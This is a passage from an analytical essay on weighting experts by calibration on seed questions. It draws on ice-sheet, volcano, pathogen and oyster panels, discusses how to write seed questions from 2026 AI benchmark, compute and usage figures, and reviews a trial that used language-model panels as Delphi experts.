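So something general predicts accuracy across a range of subjects, but it doesn't seem to be calibration on general knowledge. The calibration score from a general-knowledge quiz was among the least informative of the 20, for weak and strong performers alike, and Merkle and colleagues dropped it when they designed a shorter test that adapts to each person.

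Their appendix gives the correlation between each pair of scores in the first study. The median correlation with the other 19 scores was 0.47 for the pattern puzzles but only 0.21 for the calibration score. The calibration score's highest correlation, 0.44, was with the share of quiz questions a person answered correctly, so it partly reflected how much trivia the person knew.

The study measured calibration in only one subject, so it does not directly test whether calibration is general. A noisy calibration score would also correlate weakly with everything. Merkle and colleagues judge each test by how much it adds to a single overall measure of ability. They say the assumption of a single ability is surely wrong, so a test that looks uninformative might still capture a particular part of forecasting skill. Still, these results give little support for weighting experts by their scores on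 a trivia quiz.

The institute's one-hour test does better by including real forecasts. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates (how often something happens in general) and skill at updating probabilities on new evidence predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. *Telling the Future* reports that an earlier version explained over 60% of the variance, and that its cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. Part of the test's predictive power therefore comes from having people make forecasts, the same task it is meant to predict. The drawback is that someone has to wait a month or more for the forecasts to resolve.

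These tests are less useful for choosing among experts than for screening the public. A third of superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile on the one-hour test. According to the newsletter, the test is better at finding the worst forecasters than the best, and Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests gave more information about people of lower ability.

An expert panel is also much less varied than a sample of the public. Suppose AI researchers' scores on such a test are half as spread out as those of the 1,194 participants. If the relationship between scores and accuracy is otherwise the same, the correlation falls from 0.67 to about 0.41, and the share of variance explained from 45% to 17%. The forecasting questions in those studies could also be understood by laypeople. On a question about the cost of a training run, differences in knowledge could easily matter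 more than differences in reasoning.

### From one kind of judgment to another

Skill may also fail to carry over between tasks within the same subject. In the two studies mentioned earlier, which Hanea and Nane cite, experts who were better at giving ranges tended to be worse at judging dependence.

Stating a range is quite different from judging dependence. An expert stating a range asks how far off their estimate might be, while one judging dependence works out how much learning one quantity should change their view of another. An analyst might ask, "If AI agents turn out to do more freelance work than your median, what is the chance that cybercrime losses are also above your median?" An answer of 50% means the first fact makes no difference, and an answer near 100% means that if the first quantity is above its median, the second almost always is too. An expert can give perfect ranges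 for both quantities without knowing which answer is right.

Dependence between failures makes a large difference to forecasts of disasters that require several things to go wrong. If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent and 10% if they always occur together. Seeds that test only single quantities don't show which experts to believe about dependence, so the analyst would need separate seeds for it, such as how often models that passed one safety test also passed another.

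Using experts' calibration on quantities to weight their probabilities for events is a further extrapolation. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues point out that all the evidence for performance weighting over equal weighting comes from ranges for continuous quantities. They compare using seed questions from adjacent subjects to transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a machine learning model from one task to another, except that seed questions provide very little data and the methods are much cruder. Using a trivia quiz with percentile answers to weight experts on the probability of an AI catastrophe would change both the subject and the task.

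### What a general-knowledge calibration test is good for

A rough calculation shows how little such a test should change an analyst's view of an expert. Suppose that hit rates on general knowledge correlate at 0.2 with hit rates on AI questions, similar to the median for the calibration score in Merkle and colleagues' data. No one has established this figure for AI, so it is only an illustration. Suppose too that hit rates average 60% in both subjects and have the same spread. The analyst should then expect a hit rate on AI questions of about 66% from an expert who got nine hits out of ten on the quiz, and about 54% from one who got three out of ten.

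If the first expert's realisations fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 in the four intervals and the second's fall 4, 1, 2 and 3, the classical model gives the first a calibration score roughly 7,000 times the second's. One could at least argue that a gap this large reflects something about the target if the seeds were relevant, but almost nothing supports that argument when the seeds are trivia. Hanea and colleagues advise against basing unequal weights on anything except past performance on similar tasks, and they explicitly warn against using self-ratings, peer ratings and citation counts.

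A very poor result is still worth following up, because the expert may have misunderstood the format. Some experts treat a 90% range as the range of likely values, or give a best guess with a token margin on each side. They will probably make the same mistake on questions about AI, even if calibration is not a general trait. The analyst can explain the format again and give them more practice before the real questions.

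These questions are best used for practice. Some analysts already train experts on sports or weather, so that the experts concentrate on expressing uncertainty instead of arguing about the subject. Hanea and colleagues know of no formal studies comparing this with practice on the panel's own subject, and think it prudent to use both.

An analyst who wants to weight experts by their general-knowledge scores should first test whether those scores predict calibration on AI questions with known answers. One panel is too small for this. With 20 experts, an observed correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.59, so the analyst would need data from many panels to tell whether the scores are useful.

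## What past panels on ice sheets, volcanoes and new pathogens were asked

Analysts have convened expert panels on questions that no one could answer from past measurements, such as how Antarctica's ice would respond to 5°C of warming or how a new virus would spread. They had to test the experts on things scientists could already measure, then decide how much a good score on those tests should count.

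### The first ice-sheet panel

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, asked how fast the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would be raising sea level in 2100. They also asked how likely it was that recent ice loss was part of a long-term trend rather than natural variation. They invited 26 leading experts. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012.

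There were only four seed questions, about recent ice behaviour that scientists had already observed, and Bamber and Aspinall say they would have liked more. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) includes a later panel's briefing note, which gives one example. Experts gave percentiles for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10, which is roughly the snow gained minus the ice lost to melting, in kilograms per square metre. A glaciologist could work towards an answer from temperature and snowfall without remembering it. But by the strict standard described earlier, this is an adjacent seed, because Iceland's ice caps belong to the roughly 0.5% of the world's glacier ice that lies outside Greenland and Antarctica.

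A test with four seed questions is also very lenient. Suppose one true value falls below an expert's 90% range, one falls above, and the other two fall inside, one on each side of the median. The expert still gets a calibration score of about 0.25.

Even so, only five of the 13 experts received more than a negligible weight, and some received none, as De Vries and van de Wal (2016) point out in *Response to commentary*. They also quote a finding from the study's supplement that the experts' ratings of their own expertise on the seed questions were unrelated to their weights.

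Weighting made a large difference to the panel's estimate of the chance of a long-term trend. With equal weights, the estimate was about 60% in both years. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. When five people carry nearly all the weight, one or two of them changing their minds can cause a rise like that. De Vries and van de Wal raise another possibility, that the weights themselves changed between the two surveys. They could not check this because they could not reproduce the published averages from the published data.

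The weighted answers implied that the ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The two surveys gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.988. This shows that the panel was consistent, though its answers could still be wrong.

In a follow-up trial, nine experts estimated the sea-level rise by 2100 if the planet warms by 3°C. Equal weighting gave a mean of 61.5 cm. Performance weighting left only two experts with any weight and gave 33.5 cm.

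### The second ice-sheet panel

In 2018, Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and others ran a larger study with 22 experts, 13 at a workshop in Washington and nine near London. This is the ice-sheet study mentioned earlier, in which differences between questions mattered far more than differences between experts. For the target questions, the experts estimated how much each of three processes would change sea level: snow accumulating on the ice, meltwater running off it, and ice discharging into the sea. They did this for each ice sheet, for four dates from 2050 to 2300, and for warming of 2°C and 5°C.

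This time all 16 seed questions came from glaciology. According to the briefing note, analysts can make seed questions by combining past data in unfamiliar ways, so that experts have to work out an answer they have never seen.

The analysts dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions. The other 20 experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001, while their information scores differed by less than a factor of three. Eight of the 20 (40%) scored above the analysts' cut-off of 0.01. *Iceman Cometh*, Cooke's article in Resources, gives about 40% as the usual pass rate at that level.

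Two of the eight received 58% of the weight. The standard procedure for choosing a cut-off would have given those two all of it, but the analysts kept the other six so that the result would represent more people. Keeping them lowered the combined score on the seed questions only from 0.49 to 0.48.

Bamber and colleagues report enough results to separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the weights. The table shows the mean rise in sea level from the ice sheets by 2100 with 5°C of warming, beyond the rise expected if the ice sheets kept losing ice at their 2000–2010 rate.

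| Weighting | Experts with any weight | Mean rise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | 20 | 86 cm |
| Equal weights for those above the cut-off | 8 | 63 cm |
| Performance weights for those above the cut-off | 8 | 59 cm |

Of the 27 cm between the first row and the last, 23 cm came from dropping the 12 experts who failed and only 4 cm from grading those who passed. The figures imply that the 12 expected a rise of about a metre on average, some 60% more than the experts who passed. Dropping those who failed the seed questions therefore removed many of the more alarmed experts. That may have been right, but it means the answer depends heavily on how relevant those 16 questions were.

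The case for dropping the 12 experts who missed the cut-off is weaker than their individual scores suggest. The equal-weighted combination of all 20 experts had a calibration score of 0.13, well above the cut-off. The performance-weighted combination scored 0.63 and was more informative, but the two were compared on the same seed questions that set the weights.

Performance weighting didn't lead the panel to play down the risk, either. Cooke compares the panel's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise by 2100 under high emissions, 49 cm, with the 19 cm in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

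The result was also fairly stable. Leaving out any one seed changed the combined answer by much less than the experts differed from one another. The American and European groups, weighted separately, had medians of 44 and 42 cm for 2100 with 5°C of warming, although only two of the Europeans had passed. But these checks can't reveal a fault that all 16 seeds share.

Seed questions also can't show whether an expert has understood the target question. During the second workshop, the analysts discovered that four of the 22 experts had estimated all the ice that would flow into the sea, rather than only the part that would raise sea level. That part is smaller because some of the ice already sits below the waterline. One of the four had a high calibration score and a large weight, so the analysts had to correct that expert's figures using an ice-sheet model.

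### The Soufrière Hills volcano

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995. As the eruption continued, Aspinall's panels assessed the changing danger to people on the island. Over 14 years, experts assessed the same quantities more than 70 times, with some turnover in membership. Bamber and colleagues cite this as evidence that the method performs consistently.

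Cooke and others studied 33 later panels using online data that leave out the continuing work on Montserrat. Their results therefore don't show how scores varied among the volcanologists or how weighting changed their answers.

When a panel meets every ten weeks about the same volcano, some questions from one meeting have usually been settled by the next. An analyst can then score experts on their answers about that volcano and rely less on measurements from other eruptions. Ordinary changes over a few weeks still differ from the rare explosion that would kill people, but the gap is much smaller than the one between an Icelandic ice cap and the collapse of West Antarctica.

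### New pathogens and an oyster parasite

Researchers have also used Cooke's method to study diseases about which little was known. *SEJ applications* (2022), a bibliography on his website, lists several studies of prion diseases, which are fatal brain diseases caused by misfolded proteins. One team published a panel's judgments of the risks in 2011 and a repeat elicitation in 2012. Other studies covered chronic wasting disease, which affects deer, and the risk of prions in fertility drugs made from urine. In 2020, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 in English primary schools, including how children's contacts could spread it and how many returning pupils would be infected.

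Prion diseases can take years to appear, so a panel can't wait for new human cases to settle its seed questions. The obvious substitutes are animal experiments and the history of earlier outbreaks. In a fast epidemic, new figures come out every week, so an analyst could ask for next week's number of cases in a particular region. But that number depends on how many people get tested as well as how many are infected. An expert who knew the testing system well could score highly without understanding how the virus spreads among children. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, because they depend on who looks for and reports incidents.

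The neatest solution comes from oysters. The target was the effect of the parasite *Bonamia ostreae* on the oyster *Ostrea chilensis*. The pairing was new and there were hardly any data, so domain seeds were impossible. As Hanea and Nane explain, the analysts used two pairings that scientists had already studied:

| | *Ostrea chilensis* | *Ostrea edulis* |
|---|---|---|
| *Bonamia ostreae* | Target | Seeds |
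| *Bonamia exitiosa* | Seeds | |

The first set of seeds is about the same parasite in a different host, so an expert has to know how the parasite behaves to do well. The second is about the same oyster with a different infection, which requires knowing how the oyster copes with infection. Someone who knows only about the parasite or only about the oyster should do poorly on the other set. This is much better than asking about shellfish diseases in general.

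The design can't test how well experts predict effects that occur only when the oyster and the parasite meet. If *Ostrea chilensis* is particularly vulnerable to *Bonamia ostreae*, neither set of seed questions will show which experts would have predicted it. Hanea and Nane use the case to explain how to choose seed questions and report no scores from it, so the design is a good idea, but the case is not yet evidence that it works.

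### Did the seeds test the right skill?

The published dispute over the first ice-sheet panel was mostly about what the analysts did after the scoring. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, call the seeds "core-knowledge questions" but don't examine whether they were the right ones. They argue that weighting hid how much the experts disagreed, and that a few experts with both high estimates and high weights pulled up the top of the range. When they reanalysed the same answers and gave every expert equal weight, the 95th percentile for 2100 fell from 84 cm to 53 cm.

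That gap does not isolate the effect of the seed questions, because de Vries and van de Wal also changed the averaging method. They show that the result depends on the curve an analyst fits to the experts' percentiles, too. With the weights unchanged, different reasonable curves put the 95th percentile anywhere from about 70 to 120 cm. In their later response they add that five people are too few to speak for "the experts", at least without some discussion.

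*A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) replies that the critics' method amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, and that this works badly. If one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 100 to 110, averaging gives 50 to 60, a range neither believes. In 18 of 33 panels, combinations made this way had calibration scores below 0.05. The paper's main defence of the seed questions is that scientists can check the people who judge the uncertainty, even if they cannot check their models of the distant future against measurements.

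A sceptic should challenge this defence. The climatic balance of an Icelandic ice cap depends on a year's snowfall and melting, whereas the top of the range for 2100 depends on whether warm seawater can undermine West Antarctica and whether the ice then retreats faster than it can recover. An expert could be excellent at estimating the first without having any special insight into the second. The same objection would apply to a volcano panel scored on past gas readings, or a virus panel scored on last month's cases.

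One reply is that the seed questions pick out people who know the limits of their knowledge. A glaciologist who knows nothing about Iceland can still score well by giving a suitably wide range. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) makes a similar claim, that the method finds people who judge uncertainty well, who may not be those with the highest reputations. This is reasonable, but it assumes that someone who judges uncertainty well about annual snowfall will also do so about the collapse of an ice sheet, and the evidence on transfer between subjects is mixed at best.

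Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke also compare the seed questions to a test for climate models. Researchers give more weight to models that reproduce past Arctic temperatures, and the three suggest weighting experts the same way. The comparison is fair, but it has the same weakness, because a model can match the past century and still lack the process that matters in the next one.

The second panel's results suggest that the seed questions did not settle the hardest question. Kurowicka and colleagues report that the two experts with the most weight expected sea-level rises of 79 cm and 43 cm by 2100 with 5°C of warming. Among the eight who passed, one put the 95th percentile just below 1 metre and another at 2.1 metres. The full panel of 22 was also split almost evenly on whether recent changes in West Antarctica came from natural variation or from outside causes such as warming.

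The seeds also covered only single quantities, so they didn't test the judgments that mattered most for the worst outcomes. Those were estimates of how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. For example, if Greenland's ice discharge exceeded an expert's 95th percentile, the expert had to estimate the chance that meltwater runoff would exceed its 95th percentile too. Including these estimates raised the probability of more than 2 metres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100 from 1% to 4.8%. The analysts applied the same weights to both kinds of judgment, although, as noted earlier, people who are good at one may be worse at the other.

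### What carries over to AI

The oyster design carries over best to AI. If the target question is how much a new AI model will help beginners break into company networks, one set of seed questions could cover how much the same model helped beginners with a different task, such as finding faults in industrial equipment. Another set could cover how much an older model helped beginners break into networks. An expert who does well on both sets understands the new model and the problem of network break-ins. As with the oysters, the seed questions would miss any effect that appears only when the new model is used on the target problem.

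The second ice-sheet panel also fixed the background conditions, which is worth copying. It gave its experts set amounts of warming, so they could judge how the ice would respond without predicting how much emissions would warm the climate. An AI panel could similarly state what a model can do and who has access to it, then ask about the resulting harm. This makes it easier to find matching seed questions, though someone still has to estimate how likely those conditions are.

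An analyst should also work out what the rejected experts believed, as is possible with the ice-sheet figures. If the seed questions about AI exclude most of the experts who are worried about catastrophe, or most of those who aren't, readers need to know that before they see the weighted answer. One glaciologist misread the target question despite a high score, so it makes sense to have every expert explain the target question back to the analyst.

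AI doesn't have a long record, and Bamber and Aspinall call the ice record short too. Continuous observations of whole ice sheets began only in 1992, and earlier data are poor. They also think Greenland and West Antarctica probably have thresholds beyond which ice loss can't be reversed, so the past may be a poor guide for ice sheets too.

The more important difference is that ice follows fixed physical laws, while no such laws link one year's AI systems to the next. Ice melts and flows by the same laws in Iceland and Antarctica, and will still do so in 2100, so an expert who understood a glacier in 2010 still had relevant knowledge when the second panel met in 2018. In AI, the best agent's success rate on the freelance projects described earlier rose about sixfold over a handful of model releases. People also keep finding new uses for the models, while companies add safeguards and attackers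 look for ways round them, and all of them can react to predictions in a way that a glacier can't.

Seed questions about AI therefore go out of date quickly. A question about Iceland's ice caps in 2010 could still fairly test a glaciologist's judgment years later, provided the glaciologist didn't know the answer. A question about what AI agents could do in 2025 would now mainly test whether the expert remembers 2025, and someone who judged those agents well may have stopped following the field since.

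## Writing questions from recent benchmark, compute and deployment facts

Seed questions about AI go out of date quickly, so an analyst may want to write them from facts that are only weeks or months old. Companies and research groups constantly publish test results, revenue and user numbers, and no expert has seen them all. The analyst can score the experts on the day they answer, as long as someone supervises them so they can't look up the answers. But facts about AI whose true value is beyond dispute are surprisingly hard to find.

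### Where to find the facts

The main sources on capabilities are benchmark leaderboards and the documents that developers publish with a new model, including system cards (technical reports on a model's abilities and risks). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists results on about 40 tests. The organisation that built a test is usually a better source than a developer, because it has less reason to favour one model. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games under 12 different settings.

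Epoch AI publishes data on the training compute of well-known models, on AI chips and on data centres. Many of these numbers are estimates. Companies' spending forecasts are firmer, though they measure dollars instead of computation.

Analysts can write deployment questions from company filings on revenue, company announcements of user numbers, and official statistics such as the US Census Bureau's surveys of whether businesses use AI. They can also use independent counts, such as the share of new mathematics papers whose authors acknowledge using AI, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports.

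Press reports and market research can lead an analyst to a company's figures. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* (2026) summarises the second-quarter results of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Sacra, a research firm, tracks ChatGPT's users. The analyst should still check each number against the company's own page. For example, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) confirms The Decoder's figure of 82% growth in cloud revenue.

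### Eight draft questions

Each question needs a named source and a cut-off date, the day on which the answer must be correct. Without a date, "What is the top score on ARC-AGI-3?" has no fixed answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored at least 62.7%.

Experts would answer each of these questions with percentiles:

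| Question | Background for the expert | Source and cut-off date (2026) | Realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2), a test of research-level mathematics, did Claude Opus 5 solve? | Fable 5, from the same company, solved 87.8% | OpenAI, 3 September | 73.2% |
| What did GPT-6 Astra score on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, at maximum effort in ARC Prize's standard setup? | The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% | ARC Prize, 3 September | 62.7% |
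| What did GPT-6 Astra score on ExploitBench, using only software flaws from June to August 2026? | It scored 100% on the original test | OpenAI, 3 September | 39.0% |
| What was the midpoint of Alphabet's forecast for its investment in 2026? | The previous forecast was $180–190 billion | The Decoder, 22 July | $200 billion |
| What was Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter? | It was about $13.6 billion a year earlier | The Decoder, 22 July | $24.8 billion |
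| How many monthly users did Google announce for the Gemini app? | It had 750 million in February | The Decoder, 22 July | 950 million |
| How many weekly users did OpenAI announce for ChatGPT? | It had more than 900 million in February | Sacra, 2 November | 1.2 billion |
| What percentage of August's mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use? | The figure for April was 4% | Epoch AI, 18 September | 25% |

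The background gives experts something to reason from. The full ExploitBench question might read: "OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, with its usual safeguards switched off. The model scored 100% on the original set of flaws. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. What did the model score on that set?" An expert who assumes the second score was also close to 100% will be far off, so a good estimate depends on judging how much of the perfect score came from old flaws that were in the model's training data, and how much harder the new ones are.

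The two questions about users are weaker because an expert could do well on them by extending a trend or by knowing that companies like to announce round numbers. The question about mathematics papers is better because a straight line through the earlier figures would probably have missed the jump to 25%. Answering it also requires judging how quickly mathematicians adopt AI and how willing they are to admit using it.

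None of the eight asks about training compute, because the analyst would seldom know the answer well enough to mark anyone wrong.

### Benchmarks that change

The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2), 97.6%, is too close to the limit for percentiles to work well in a seed question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the test has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 private ones. Claude Opus 5's score of 73.2% is a better seed because it leaves experts room on both sides. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer test, built from unsolved conjectures, on which scores are too close to zero. GPT-6 Astra settled two of its 68 tasks (3%), and the other four models settled none.

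A score on 41 problems also depends a good deal on luck. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones and a model can solve 73% of such problems, its score will vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points. An expert who knew the 73% exactly would therefore still need a 90% range extending about 11 points either side of it. Experts who don't consider how few problems there are will tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the seed tests whether they allow for small samples, a useful habit that has little to do with AI.

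The test itself may turn out to be faulty. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on the old version of Tier 4 with 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In May, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. In June, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. If no model could have got credit for those 19 problems, a perfect model would have scored 62%. An expert who judged GPT-5.4 Pro's mathematical ability correctly might then have looked too optimistic.

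Published scores can also change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page. On the afternoon of 3 September, the page listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on Tier 4. Three hours later it listed 78%, and the next day 83%. The page has since gone back to 87.8%. Tier 4 has 41 problems, so the largest of these changes amounts to four problems.

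Suppose an expert had given 75%, 82% and 86% as their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for that score. The true value would be above the expert's range on the first version of the page, between the 5th percentile and the median on the second, and between the median and the 95th percentile on the third. In the earlier example with ten seeds, moving one realisation from a middle interval to an outer one cut the calibration score from 0.83 to 0.31, so an expert's weight could depend on when the analyst loaded the page.

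An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that such changes are common just before a launch. Two Stanford researchers suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Whoever is right, an analyst only needs to save a dated copy of the page and drop any result that has changed since publication.

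The test setup can matter more than any of this. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best. In one that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness and 35.2% in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

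OpenAI's launch page shows Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. TNW also found that François Chollet of ARC Prize had given the standard figure as 66%. A seed that asks only for "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" therefore has at least two defensible answers, and an expert could be marked wrong for giving one of them. OpenAI also notes that its page reports the model's highest scores at any level of effort, which will tend to be above those from a single ordinary run.

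Another weakness of scores that combine many tests is that their makers keep changing which tests they include. TNW says the research firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra on its Intelligence Index. A day later, the firm replaced the index with a harder version. A seed question about a benchmark should therefore state the version, harness, effort level, publisher and date.

### Compute figures that are estimates

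Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so the supposed true value is often an outsider's estimate. A common method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run. Suppose the top speed is known, the number of chips and the length of the run are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, and the share is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. If these are 90% limits and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined error is a factor of

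$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2} \approx 2.9.$$

An estimate that could be three times too high or too low is still useful for following trends over years in which compute grows many times over. It is much less useful for scoring experts, and it hurts the most knowledgeable experts most.

Suppose two experts are perfectly calibrated about the real compute of various models. One knows little and gives 90% ranges that extend a factor of 5 either side of the median, while the other is well informed and gives 90% ranges that extend only a factor of 2. The analyst scores both against estimates with an error of a factor of 3. If the estimates' errors are unrelated to the experts' own, the less informed expert's ranges will contain the estimate about 83% of the time and the well-informed expert's only about 62%.

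With ten such seeds, the vague expert would get roughly eight hits and the well-informed expert roughly six. As in the earlier example with the same numbers of hits, the vague expert's calibration score would be about eight times the well-informed expert's, and the well-informed expert's higher information score would not nearly make up the difference.

An expert's errors may also be related to the errors in the estimate. An expert who has read the same leaks about chip numbers as the estimator will tend to agree with the estimate, even if the leaks are wrong. Experts would then score well on the seed for sharing a source.

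An analyst can limit the effect of error in the realisation by scoring every expert twice, once with the low end of its error range and once with the high end. If the realisation moves to a different interval for more than one or two experts, the question isn't fit for use. This check favours questions about very large differences, such as the growth in compute over a decade, but experts tend to know those already.

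Another option is to ask what estimate Epoch's database gave for a model on a certain date. That question has a definite answer, but it partly tests how well experts can predict Epoch's methods. The Alphabet question doesn't depend on such estimates. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for 2026, and the company later raised the forecast to $180–190 billion and then to $195–205 billion. An expert who foresaw the last increase had some sense of how fast demand for computing was growing. But the money also pays for buildings and electrical equipment, and chip prices change, so the forecast is only a rough guide to how much computation the money will buy.

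### Users, revenue and other company figures

Companies usually report a clear number without clearly defining what it counts. In early 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly active users for ChatGPT. It later announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users", without specifying a period in the passage that CTV News quotes. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one. People who use OpenAI's models through another company's product might count towards the later figure but not the earlier one. An expert asked only for "ChatGPT's users" could therefore give an answer that is right for one figure and wrong for the other.

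When Google announced 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app in 2025, it did not specify whether the total included people who use Gemini inside other Google products. 9to5Google inferred that it did not (*Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers*, 2025). Asking experts for the ratio of Gemini's users to ChatGPT's would be a mistake, because Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users.

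"More than 900 million" also gives only a lower limit. If an expert's 95th percentile is 910 million, nobody outside the company can tell whether the true number falls inside the expert's range. Both questions about users in the table therefore ask for the figure the company announced. The drawback is that they partly test knowledge of how companies choose their announcements, which tend to come when the number is flattering.

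Revenue from a quarterly report is safer to ask about than the figures companies quote elsewhere, because accounting rules define it and auditors and regulators can challenge it. Those other figures can measure something quite different. For example, OpenAI reported that an advertising trial reached more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) in under six weeks. ARR is what current sales would bring in if they continued for a year. Even at a rate of $100 million a year from the first day, the advertisements would have earned less than $12 million in those six weeks.

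Outside counts also depend on definitions, but the people who produce them have less reason to choose a flattering one. Epoch counts the mathematicians who acknowledge using AI, who may not be all those who use it, so a change in what journals or colleagues expect could raise the figure without any change in how people work. Epoch also reports that 6% of papers credit AI with a substantial contribution to the research, so the question has to specify which of the two shares it is about.

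### A trial with panels of language models

Even sound benchmark facts may not be a good test for people who estimate risk. The closest thing to a trial of the idea is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which used AI models as the experts. Lorenz and Fritz studied whether language models could replace human panels in estimating risks that nobody can measure. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of the group's views, and then revise. Each panel was five copies of one model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

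Before using the panels on risks, Lorenz and Fritz tested them on three cybersecurity benchmarks with known results. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges and results for 20 AI agents. CyberGym has 1,507 software flaws and results for 23 agents. BountyBench has 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and results for how often ten agents could detect, exploit and repair them. The researchers hid one result at a time, showed the panel the rest along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number.

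The estimates were good. For the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation with the true results was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. Part of the correlation on BountyBench came from knowing that agents repair flaws far more often than they detect them. Within a single type of task, the correlation fell to 0.71.

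The panels' estimates clearly relied on prior information about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Recall of published results doesn't fully explain the panels' accuracy. When asked for the Cybench scores from memory, GPT-5.1 missed by 18.9 points on average and Opus by 13.4, compared with less than 5 for each in the main test. Errors were only slightly larger on results that appeared after the models' training data ended.

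The panelists' ranges were much worse than their estimates, containing the true value 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals, and they did not ask for a 90% range in these tests. But the classical model scores ranges, so a human expert whose ranges missed this often could score very badly. In the first worked example, Expert B's ranges also contained about 40% of the true values, and Expert B scored 0.0018.

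The researchers then compared the panels with human experts on quantities whose true values are unknown. In a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. The two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5. On the sea-level questions from the second ice-sheet panel, the models' estimates were close to the humans' for some near-term figures but were about half the human median for 2050 under high warming.

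A third comparison, based on a study of ransomware by Steve Barrett and colleagues, exposed an ambiguous question. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 when victims pay, and said that 30% of them do. Human experts estimated the ransom among victims who pay. Four of the five panelists in each model's panel started from 30% of $550,000, or about $165,000. One Opus panelist read the question correctly but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' answers. Once the researchers reworded the question, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000. An analyst could also run seed questions past a panel of models to find ambiguous ones cheaply before any human expert sees them.

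### What the trial implies for human experts

Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on benchmarks as a necessary condition for a panel to understand the subject, not as proof that it does. It's reasonable to apply the same test to people, since someone who knows the models should beat someone who doesn't, just as the panels did far better with the agents' names than without them. The test also identified a weaker panelist, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose average error on Cybench was 10.8 points, more than twice that of any other model.

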